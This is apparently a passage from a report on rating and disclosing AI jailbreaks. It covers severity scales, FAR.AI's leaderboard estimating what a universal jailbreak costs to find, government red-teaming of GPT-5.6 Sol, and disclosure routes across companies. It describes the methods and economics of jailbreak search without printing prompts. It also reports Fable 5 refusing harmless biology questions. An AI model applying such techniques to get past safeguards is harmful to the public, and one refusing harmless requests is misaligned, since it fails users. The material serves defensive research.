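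Whoever assesses a jailbreak scores it on four axes and adds up the results.

When scoring capability gain, assessors count other AI models among the tools an attacker already has. The top score of 4 is for answers that match a domain expert's or greatly speed up experts' work, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable answers score lower because the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the good ones. If the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

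The second axis is breadth, the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but the assessment continues.

Ease of weaponization covers the effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill here is with language models, not the cybersecurity skill that capability gain concerns. A jailbreak could therefore be simple to use but help only expert hackers, or help beginners but take a lot of careful prompting.

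Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person reported in confidence, can score zero.

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak cannot be fixed soon, if it is more dangerous when combined with other known problems, or if a single answer is severe enough to need its own response. The rule limits a company's ability to play down a jailbreak in its own product, but it also means that nobody can correct a level the formula sets too high.

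Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a well-known database attack, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

If Anthropic's tests on weaker models were right, scoring of the Amazon jailbreak would also stop at the first axis, with a rating of CJS-0. That would settle the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. But an official worried about what the same technique might unlock next would not accept a score based only on the answers seen so far.

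### Why the same jailbreak can score differently later

Anthropic uses a hypothetical jailbreak to show how a score can change. The jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021.

A jailbreak technique that found this flaw in December 2021, before anyone else could, would have provided a large capability gain. If the technique found only this flaw, it would still score zero for breadth, so the total score might understate the danger to the many systems running the software. This is one reason to let assessors raise the severity level.

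Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak producing the same answer today would add no capability beyond existing tools. It would be rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

Discoverability can move a score in the other direction. The table follows an imaginary jailbreak over time, with scores invented on the assumption that every axis runs from 0 to 4.

| Stage | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
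|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher reports it in confidence | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| A few other groups work it out | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Someone posts it on a public forum | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Free tools can do the same things | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | CJS-0 |

The rule against lowering a score applies within each assessment, so it doesn't prevent the drop in the last row. A company can still reassess a jailbreak when the facts change.

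The rising scores give a company a reason to fix a confidentially reported jailbreak before it spreads, even if its current level is low. If the jailbreak spread as fast as the public prompts of 2023, a company that waited for a higher score would have about three weeks to respond before the jailbreak reached a wider audience, and less if the company noticed the forum post late.

Assessors can score discoverability only from what they know. A jailbreak that foreign trainers taught to Boko Haram commanders in closed sessions would look obscure to a company that had never seen it on a forum. When an outside researcher reports a technique in confidence, the company also cannot know how many other people have found it. A score of zero may mean only that the company hasn't seen the technique anywhere else.

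### Weaknesses of the scale

Adding up the axes can rank a jailbreak that gives attackers little new capability above one that gives them a lot. If every axis again runs from 0 to 4, a public jailbreak that is broad and easy to use but only slightly more helpful than existing tools would score 13 (1 + 4 + 4 + 4). A confidential jailbreak that takes some skill to use and gives expert-level help with one type of attack might score 6 (4 + 1 + 1 + 0). Assessors could raise the second score but not lower the first. Multiplying capability gain by the other axes would partly fix this, because a small gain would then keep the whole score small.

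A jailbreak's capability gain is measured against existing tools, so it also depends on other companies' safeguards. If one company's safeguards are so weak that anyone can get harmful answers from its model, jailbreaks of other companies' models provide less gain. When that company improves its safeguards, the gain from the other jailbreaks rises again, even though they haven't changed. The draft also doesn't clearly settle whether a model counts as an available tool if people have to jailbreak it first. Comparisons with open-weight models are more stable because nobody can withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

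CNAS published its own four axes a few days before Anthropic's draft. Three resemble Anthropic's and cover how many kinds of request a jailbreak unblocks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, "depth", has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's version. It distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single exchange from one that lasts through a long conversation or a task the model carries out by itself, a difference that matters most for long projects.

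CNAS also proposes a standing government process to reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models across the industry. This would also address the problem that a company can currently apply Anthropic's scale to its own product. Assessors could honestly disagree about whether a capability gain rates a 1 or a 2, and a company that wants to keep selling a model has an interest in the result.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses the proposal alongside the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the 0-to-10 rating that software companies use for security flaws. A software flaw's basic rating describes the flaw itself and usually stays the same, while separate ratings can account for new exploits. Anthropic combines both kinds of information in one number, which is more useful for deciding what to fix today but can mislead if it is given without a date.

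### 0DIN's alternative

0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI, has its own formula. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, it gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3T + 0.3D)

Each letter stands for a number from 0 to 1. *V* is the share of tested companies whose models the technique affects, and *M* is the share of tested models it affects. *T* measures how well the technique adapts to different subjects, and *D* measures how dangerous the resulting answers are.

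A technique's reach across companies and models can therefore contribute up to four of the ten points. Anthropic's scale has no axis for reach, so a jailbreak that works only on Fable gets the same rating as one that works on every company's model if their four scores match.

0DIN's formula doesn't account for what attackers can already do without a technique or how easily they can obtain it, so a jailbreak's score stays the same when the jailbreak becomes public or when free tools offer the same capabilities. In the Amazon case, other companies' models produced the same answers as Fable. Anthropic treats this as a reason to score the jailbreak at zero, whereas 0DIN's formula raises the score for each additional company whose safeguards a technique gets past.

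0DIN also lacks Anthropic's rule that a zero on the first axis ends the assessment. A technique that worked on every company's model and every subject but produced only harmless answers would score 7. One that produced extremely dangerous answers on every subject, but worked on only one company in five and one model in ten, would score 6.65. But 0DIN's eligibility threshold may exclude the harmless technique before anyone ranks it.

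The difference is partly because the scores serve different purposes. A bounty programme covering many companies has to rank reports against each other, and a technique that affects all of them deserves attention even if no single company would consider it urgent. Anthropic's scores are meant to help it decide how quickly to act on its own model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that people are using to carry out a devastating attack on power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying a preliminary defence as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

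### Changes after the return

In August, Anthropic loosened some of Fable's restrictions by narrowing its biology classifier, as described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The classifier now blocks far fewer harmless biology requests than it did at launch, but it keeps a safety margin and still blocks dual-use requests. The change should help with the science questions that Fable refused in June.

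In September, Anthropic also revised the 30-day data retention by introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Zero retention removes a serious objection from business customers. But Anthropic presumably can't search past conversations it hasn't kept when it learns of a new jailbreak, so the automated monitoring has to recognise misuse as it happens.

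The largest change is that security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks can get advanced capabilities and cybersecurity classifiers that block less. In July, Anthropic had said it would block high-risk dual-use requests until it had better ways to limit them to trusted people. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on October 6, describes three levels of access for these professionals. The public models, which by then included Fable 5.1, still block most cybersecurity work, and Anthropic says it is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding.

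This partly answers Moussouris and Stamos, since verified defenders no longer face the same filter as anonymous attackers. It also lets Anthropic keep a wide safety margin on its public models without denying professionals the help they need. However, small teams and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify than large companies. Verified accounts will also be more attractive to thieves than ordinary ones, and people were already buying stolen Claude sessions before verification gave accounts any extra access.

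## Measuring what it costs to find a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's draft scale rates jailbreaks that somebody has already found. To decide how much to spend on prevention, a company also needs to know how hard the next one will be to find. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak with its AI Security Leaderboard, which compares four hosted models: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

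### One set of attacks for four models

Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. This round took 240,000 prompts across the four models. If an attack worked on at least half of a domain's requests, they tried it on 24 new ones. If it passed that round too, they tried it on all 72. An attack with a true success rate of 75% had about a 3% chance of dropping out in the first round, so this screening probably lost few good attacks.

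The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain. The costs are for the random attacks.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

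Expertise raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini. The red-teamer mostly reused a few effective building blocks and did best in the same domains as the random search. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find the building blocks for some of the successful attacks in about 15 minutes with an ordinary web search.

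None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. The $58 figure for Grok is the average cost of a technique that was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement is too broad in describing $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain.

Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Its successor, Grok 4.5, had none in biology but had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four domains. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it. He adds that the line between harmful and harmless requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry. If he is right, Google and SpaceXAI already know how to build stronger safeguards but have not yet extended them to other domains.

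The grading may also partly explain the biology result. Three automated checks decided whether an answer counted as a successful jailbreak, and they missed 24% of those that human reviewers identified. In biology they missed a third. If the checks missed answers at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the threshold. They probably missed mostly borderline answers, though, and ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass the threshold. Still, Grok 4.5 and Gemini could have universal biology jailbreaks that the checks failed to count. The reviewers also examined 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and found no successful jailbreaks, so missed answers are a less likely explanation for those companies' results.

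### What the dollar figures count

The $58 is what the researchers spent on testing random attacks against Grok, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For cyber alone, the average was $24. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding a first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

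A candidate is one combination of building blocks. The imagined attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than four. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests, enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence.

Suppose each attempt costs ten cents, one candidate in 10 passes the short test and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate (8 + 0.1 × 95) and tests 50 candidates, which takes 875 attempts and costs $87.50. Without the short test, they would need 5,150 attempts, at a cost of $515. If many of the working candidates are near-duplicates, the correction raises the cost, because the pool contains one working idea rather than several.

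By the second method, a first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the first method, at $24, but the most expensive of its four vulnerable domains by the second, at $206, possibly because the cyber jailbreaks resembled each other more. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price.

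The $14,000 figure is a lower bound inferred from failed attacks. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work, so an attacker should expect to try more than 333. The researchers used this reasoning to calculate a minimum cost of $14,200. The figure is the same for Grok in biology as for Fable and Sol in every domain because it depends mainly on how long the researchers searched. Twice as many failed attacks would have roughly doubled it. The real cost for Fable or Sol could be $15,000 or $15 million, and the test can't show which of the two models is harder to jailbreak.

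FAR.AI warns that its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and are "not a price anyone would pay on a market". They cover the fees for using the models and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. An attacker without them would have to build similar tools or do the work by hand. A seller would also set a price based on what customers would pay and how long the jailbreak was likely to last.

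### Spreading the cost over many requests

A universal jailbreak costs the same to find whether the attacker uses it once or a thousand times. The table divides the discovery cost by the number of requests made before the jailbreak stops working.

| Requests | Grok 4.5, at $58 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 | Fable 5 or Sol, at $14,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $58 | $278 | $14,000 |
| 20 | $2.90 | $13.90 | $700 |
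| 100 | $0.58 | $2.78 | $140 |
| 10,000 | Under 1 cent | 3 cents | $1.40 |

Spread over 100 requests, the difference between 58 cents and $140 per request would matter to most individuals. If a technique works 75% of the time, 100 requests produce about 75 useful answers, so each useful answer costs 77 cents for Grok and $187 for the two stronger models.

The last row is closer to a seller's position. With 100 customers who each make 100 requests, even a $14,000 jailbreak costs only $1.40 per request. A high discovery cost is a much better defence against people working alone than against a business that can spread the cost across its customers. Patching limits how far the seller can spread it. If the company blocks the technique after the first 100 requests, the seller has paid $140 per request and has to find another jailbreak.

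### Whether attackers would switch to the weakest model

An attacker refused by one model will probably try others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore argues that everyone's security depends heavily on the least protected leading model that people can access. By this argument, Anthropic could double the cost of jailbreaking Fable without protecting anyone from an attacker for whom Grok is good enough.

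The argument holds only if the weakly protected model is good enough for the job, and Grok 4.5 often seems to be. In August 2026, the security company F5 Labs gave Fable 5 the highest average capability score on its leaderboard, 59.9%, and Grok 4.5 was not far behind at 53.8%. On security, Fable 5 scored 98.0 and Grok 4.5 scored 45.2, the lowest on the board and well below Grok 4.3's 70.3. XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* rates the model close to the frontier in offensive security and the best option at many mid-range budgets. Both companies sell security products, but neither has an obvious reason to overrate Grok.

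More capable models are not reliably better protected. According to Davies, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. An attacker can therefore often find a capable model with weak safeguards.

A small difference in capability can matter a lot over a long project. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake about 60% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time does so about 35% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95% of expert-level security challenges in the institute's tests and GPT-5.5 solved 85%. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the result suggests that an attacker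 who has to settle for a slightly weaker model may lose more than the average scores imply.

The weakest-model argument is therefore more convincing for tasks that several models can do, such as writing ordinary malware, than for tasks that only the most capable models can finish.

Switching also takes time and leaves records with each company the attacker tries, but a reseller can do it easily. Kriminal, the subscription chatbot described earlier, listed Grok as its main model, which fits the argument, although Grok's price could also explain the choice. Gleave expects that if every American company adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, which FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports success rates of 98% to 100% against one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

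### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

If attackers look for the weakest model, it makes sense to set a minimum standard of protection for all models. FAR.AI published one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, with the leaderboard. In version 1.0, FAR.AI asks developers to protect their models well enough that attackers can't reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks through any known or easily found combination of the techniques listed in the standard.

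FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several companies already use and have described publicly, including monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, and filtering requests and answers independently. A model that fails the standard therefore lacks protection that competitors provide, but a model that meets it may still be vulnerable to other attacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

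Even a modest common test would be useful, because there is no agreed way to compare safeguards. It would also be harder to cheat on than a list of prompts. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so a company couldn't pass by patching individual wordings. The company would have to patch whole families of jailbreaks or use a classifier that recognises harmful answers however the user asks for them.

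But a company could also pass by blocking far too much, since the test contains no harmless requests. Gleave says that Fable 5 treated a question about how sake is fermented as a biology question and switched the conversation to a weaker model. The leaderboard doesn't penalise this. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduces an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. A minimum standard would be more useful with a limit on false positives, because a company will eventually loosen a safeguard that customers find unbearable.

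### Universal jailbreaks that the toolkit missed

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and deliberately held back some others. Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol provide direct evidence of how much these omissions can matter. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model and improved its safeguards after each round of testing. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round up to the July 9 launch, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not appear to make the model less capable.

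Unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before the launch, and FAR.AI tested Sol in the following week. The two results are compatible because Sol resisted a fixed set of known attacks after experts with inside information had found other weaknesses. The institute expects further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

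Much the same happened with GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in 1,500 attacks, but the institute had earlier found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that finding the jailbreak took six hours of expert work and that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking OpenAI's fix.

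If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, six hours cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the $14,000 estimate. That estimate is a minimum only for an attacker who combines FAR.AI's building blocks at random. Gleave says a determined expert needs weeks to jailbreak the best-defended models, and two 40-hour weeks at the same rate would cost $16,000.

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks was far larger than FAR.AI's, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, while the safeguards were on. After further fixes, it solved none. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers they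 obtained were accurate, but OpenAI's result gives some reason to think that a jailbroken model's answers can be as good as its ordinary ones.

The leaderboard also leaves out narrow jailbreaks, so FAR.AI's dollar figures can't show how much a single harmful answer would cost.

### Replies and newer models

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. His objection is fair, since the test counts techniques without measuring capability gain. But 231 successes from 500 expert-chosen attacks are still evidence of a serious weakness, because each successful technique got detailed answers to most of the requests in at least one domain. Anthropic attributed its result to sustained investment in safeguards.

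FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models and to add a section on open-weight models. The July results are already out of date for some companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has newer figures from November 2026. A single jailbreak attempt on Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of success for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. On OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons.

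If jailbreak attempts were independent, someone who made 20 attempts on the topic of chemical weapons would succeed at least once about 69% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon and 25% of the time with Astra. Gray Swan used different attacks and counted individual successes, so its figures can't show whether either model has a universal jailbreak or how much it would cost to find one.

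## Who is told when a jailbreak works on several companies' models

Someone who finds a jailbreak on one company's model may discover that it also works on models from five other companies. The company that gets the first report can fix only its own model. If it keeps the report private, the other companies may not know they have a problem. If the finder publishes the technique, attackers learn it at the same time as the companies. Software security has an established way of handling flaws shared by several companies' products, and AI companies have adopted only parts of it.

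### Coordinated disclosure through CERT/CC

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, gives the maker time to fix it (the embargo) and then publishes. When a flaw affects several companies, the finder can ask a coordinator to contact them all. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988.

CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If it accepts, it contacts the companies and starts planning a public notice. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the default embargo at 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. Before publishing,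 it can share the details with trusted outsiders who might help, including companies whose products aren't vulnerable. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* describes 45 to 90 days as the normal range and advises both sides to treat a deadline as the start of a negotiation.

The deadline is partly for the finder's benefit. In CERT/CC's experience, people who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have to go public to force a fix.

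In spring 2025, CERT/CC used this process for two jailbreaks that affected chatbots from eight companies. According to *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and published the notice on April 25. The first five companies had 50 days' warning and X had 17. The notice also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected, but gives no date on which CERT/CC told Microsoft.

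CERT/CC reports that various companies changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Only DeepSeek has a statement on record, dated March 27, in which it calls the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. The case shows that a coordinator can reach at least seven companies about one jailbreak, but because the fixes are undated, we can't tell how quickly the companies acted.

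### A jailbreak from a MATS research project

In September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety research nonprofit MATS, realised that part of a project on monitoring AI agents could be turned into a universal jailbreak. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two or three hours, and confirming that it worked on three of four leading models took about three days. Barton-Cooper had planned to publish the project's code, but withheld the jailbreak prompt and began contacting the affected companies.

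Barton-Cooper later tested the prompt on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's models were not among them. The table gives the attack success rate for an earlier and a later model from six of the companies, with extended reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. An attack counted as successful only if an automated grader gave the model's answer full marks.

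| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 100% | Claude Sonnet 5, 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 99% | Muse Spark 1.1, under 1% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 Fast, 17% | Grok 4.5, 0% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, 99% | Kimi K3, 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 34% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2, 98% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 99% |

Five of the six companies' later models did better, but the reports may not have caused the improvement. Anthropic was already building classifiers against universal jailbreaks before this one existed, and Meta's newer model seems to benefit from a similar outer layer that blocks requests. Barton-Cooper says some developers fixed the jailbreak while others kept releasing new models without addressing it. There is no public list of when each company heard about the jailbreak and when it stopped working on that company's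 models, so nobody can calculate how long each company took to patch it.

The attempt to notify SpaceXAI is the best documented. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Barton-Cooper emailed the company's safety address in October 2025. The email contained screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

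At the time, Grok 4 was one of the models on which the jailbreak worked most reliably, but in later tests it gave full answers to only 11% of the requests. SpaceXAI may have strengthened its safeguards because of the email or for other reasons, but it has confirmed neither. A silent fix protects users as well as an announced one, but the finder cannot tell whether to wait, send a reminder or warn somebody else.

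### Pliny's claim of July 2026

The second withheld jailbreak is much harder to assess. In July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced but did not release a technique said to work on all leading models. No independent test of it appears to be public, and no company appears to have confirmed receiving it or announced a fix.

The claim could be true, since government testers found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol that FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks missed, and another skilled person might have done the same. But "works on all leading models" could also mean one harmful answer from each, which is a much weaker result than a universal jailbreak of each.

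Pliny had behaved differently a month earlier. Arghire identifies Pliny as the hacker who made a public claim about Fable 5 that Anthropic disputed. People can at least argue about a claim when the jailbreaker publishes some evidence, but if the whole technique stays private, only those who receive it can check the claim. Even without details, an announcement also gives other people a reason to start looking for the technique.

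A neutral tester could check such claims without publishing anything dangerous. Whoever found the jailbreak would give the prompt to an organisation such as the UK AI Security Institute, which would run it on each company's model and report how many requests it unblocked. Readers would then know whether the claim was true, and each company would know whether it had something to fix.

### Where a finder can send a report

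Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the routes for reporting a jailbreak that were available in August 2026. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper had just struggled to report one and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. But they quote the companies' terms directly. The table summarises their account.

| Company and subject | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Conditions |
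|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Paid bounty | The company must accept the applicant, who signs a secrecy agreement covering all findings |
| Anthropic, the same weapons | Paid bounty | As above; participants need consent to disclose even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Unpaid programme for Fable 5 | Open to anyone without a secrecy agreement; finders may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing |
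| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No promise of action and no way to describe a method |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | Outside the company's bounty |
| Meta | None described | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme |

These exclusions date back to at least July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's comparison, *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), listed Google's programme as excluding jailbreaks and Meta's as limited to privacy and security problems.

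Anthropic's two programmes cover different subjects and have opposite rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference. Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the government had forced Fable 5 offline, when the company badly needed to show that it took reports seriously. Another possible reason is that a leaked answer about a biological weapon could remain dangerous for decades, whereas a leaked software flaw loses much of its value once people install a fix. That is a reason to keep the harmful answers secret, but it hardly justifies stopping a finder from telling another company that its model has the same weakness.

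Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' patching experiments partly support that reply, but Anthropic estimates that fundamental weaknesses take weeks or months to fix, which is closer to Google's view.

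Even if Google is right about how long fixes take, it would benefit from hearing about jailbreaks. It could block the reported technique in the meantime and look for accounts that had already used it. A thumbs-down button is poorly suited to reporting jailbreaks because it sends Google a single bad answer, and the person who found the jailbreak has no way to explain that the same method works on hundreds of other requests.

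Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may ignore reports for fear of being sued, because a record that they knew about a problem could later help someone prove negligence. That incentive is real, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence, which an understaffed inbox would also produce. People who find jailbreaks face legal risk too, since testing for harmful answers usually breaks a company's terms of use, and the protections companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

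Despite their limits, the bounties give some people a legitimate way to report jailbreaks and a reward for doing so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have said that such programmes could help keep safeguards effective after release and encourage responsible disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Some people on the forum Hacker News objected to the secrecy terms of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, and one said they would otherwise have been interested. It is hard to know how many capable testers stay away for this reason.

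### What secrecy and publication each cost

The secrecy agreements bind the person who finds the jailbreak. They don't necessarily stop the company from warning its competitors, but the quoted terms don't require it to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may report the same jailbreak to a second company. A cautious participant would probably not report it again, so a jailbreak that works on six models could be fixed on only one.

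A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much exposure this might cause. Suppose a jailbreak works on three companies' models and ten people are already using it. Once told, company A takes 10 days to fix it, B takes 30 and C takes 90. A company that nobody tells takes 180 days to notice. If someone publishes the technique, 1,000 people use it instead of ten. The table shows the number of users multiplied by the days each model stays vulnerable, added up across the three models.

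| Who is told | Exposure, in user-days |
|---|---|
| Only company A, in secret | 3,700 |
| All three, with publication after the last fix | 1,300 |
| All three, with publication on day 45, and C hurries to meet the deadline | 850 |
| All three, with publication on day 45, and C still takes 90 days | 45,850 |

Telling all three companies cuts the exposure by almost two thirds compared with telling one. A firm deadline for publishing the technique is much harder to justify. It saves 450 user-days of exposure if C hurries and adds 44,550 if C doesn't, so it would have to make C hurry at least 99% of the time to be worthwhile. The deadline is easier to justify if C would otherwise never fix the jailbreak, because then the exposure has no end and publicity may be the only way to get C to act.

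Software makers also publish flaws so that users know to install the fix. This reason is weaker for hosted models but still applies, because other companies build products on the same models and may run their own copies. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the university's AI security response team, points out that someone who finds a flaw in one system usually isn't checking whether other companies and products share it.

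A finder can also report that a jailbreak works without publishing the technique. Barton-Cooper did roughly this, releasing the success rate for each model but sharing the prompt only with the affected companies and government testers. The proposal with Gleave would make this a rule. Secrecy agreements would cover harmful answers and full prompts. Finders could tell governments and other affected companies immediately, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

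Naming the vulnerable models while withholding the prompt puts pressure on a slow company without giving attackers a working jailbreak. It still helps attackers, who learn which models to try first. If a company would have acted without that pressure, it makes sense to wait for the fix before naming it. If a company hasn't replied after several months, attackers may well have found the weakness on their own, and its customers have a stronger claim to know.

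### Sharing between companies

Companies can also warn each other. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six participants, and includes jailbreaks among its examples of what they may share. The companies may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as improving defences, testing models or generating training data to close a known gap.

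The agreement also has to address legal problems that an informal phone call would not. Competitors can break antitrust law by exchanging information, and a company may hesitate to describe a weakness if it would then have to report it to a regulator. The Forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that its members had shared collections of jailbreaks and that this had supported their efforts to improve safety. The update gives no examples, dates or number of jailbreaks, so its description could fit anything from a weekly exchange of new techniques to an occasional transfer of old ones.

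The more obvious gap is in the Forum's membership. Of the eight companies whose chatbots CERT/CC listed in 2025, five belong to the Forum. The other three, DeepSeek, Mistral and X, do not. Neither does SpaceXAI, where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks cheapest to obtain. The Forum plans to try sharing information with leading developers outside its membership. That would help most with companies whose models are capable but poorly protected, but members might worry about giving working jailbreaks to a competitor they don't trust.

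### One report for everyone

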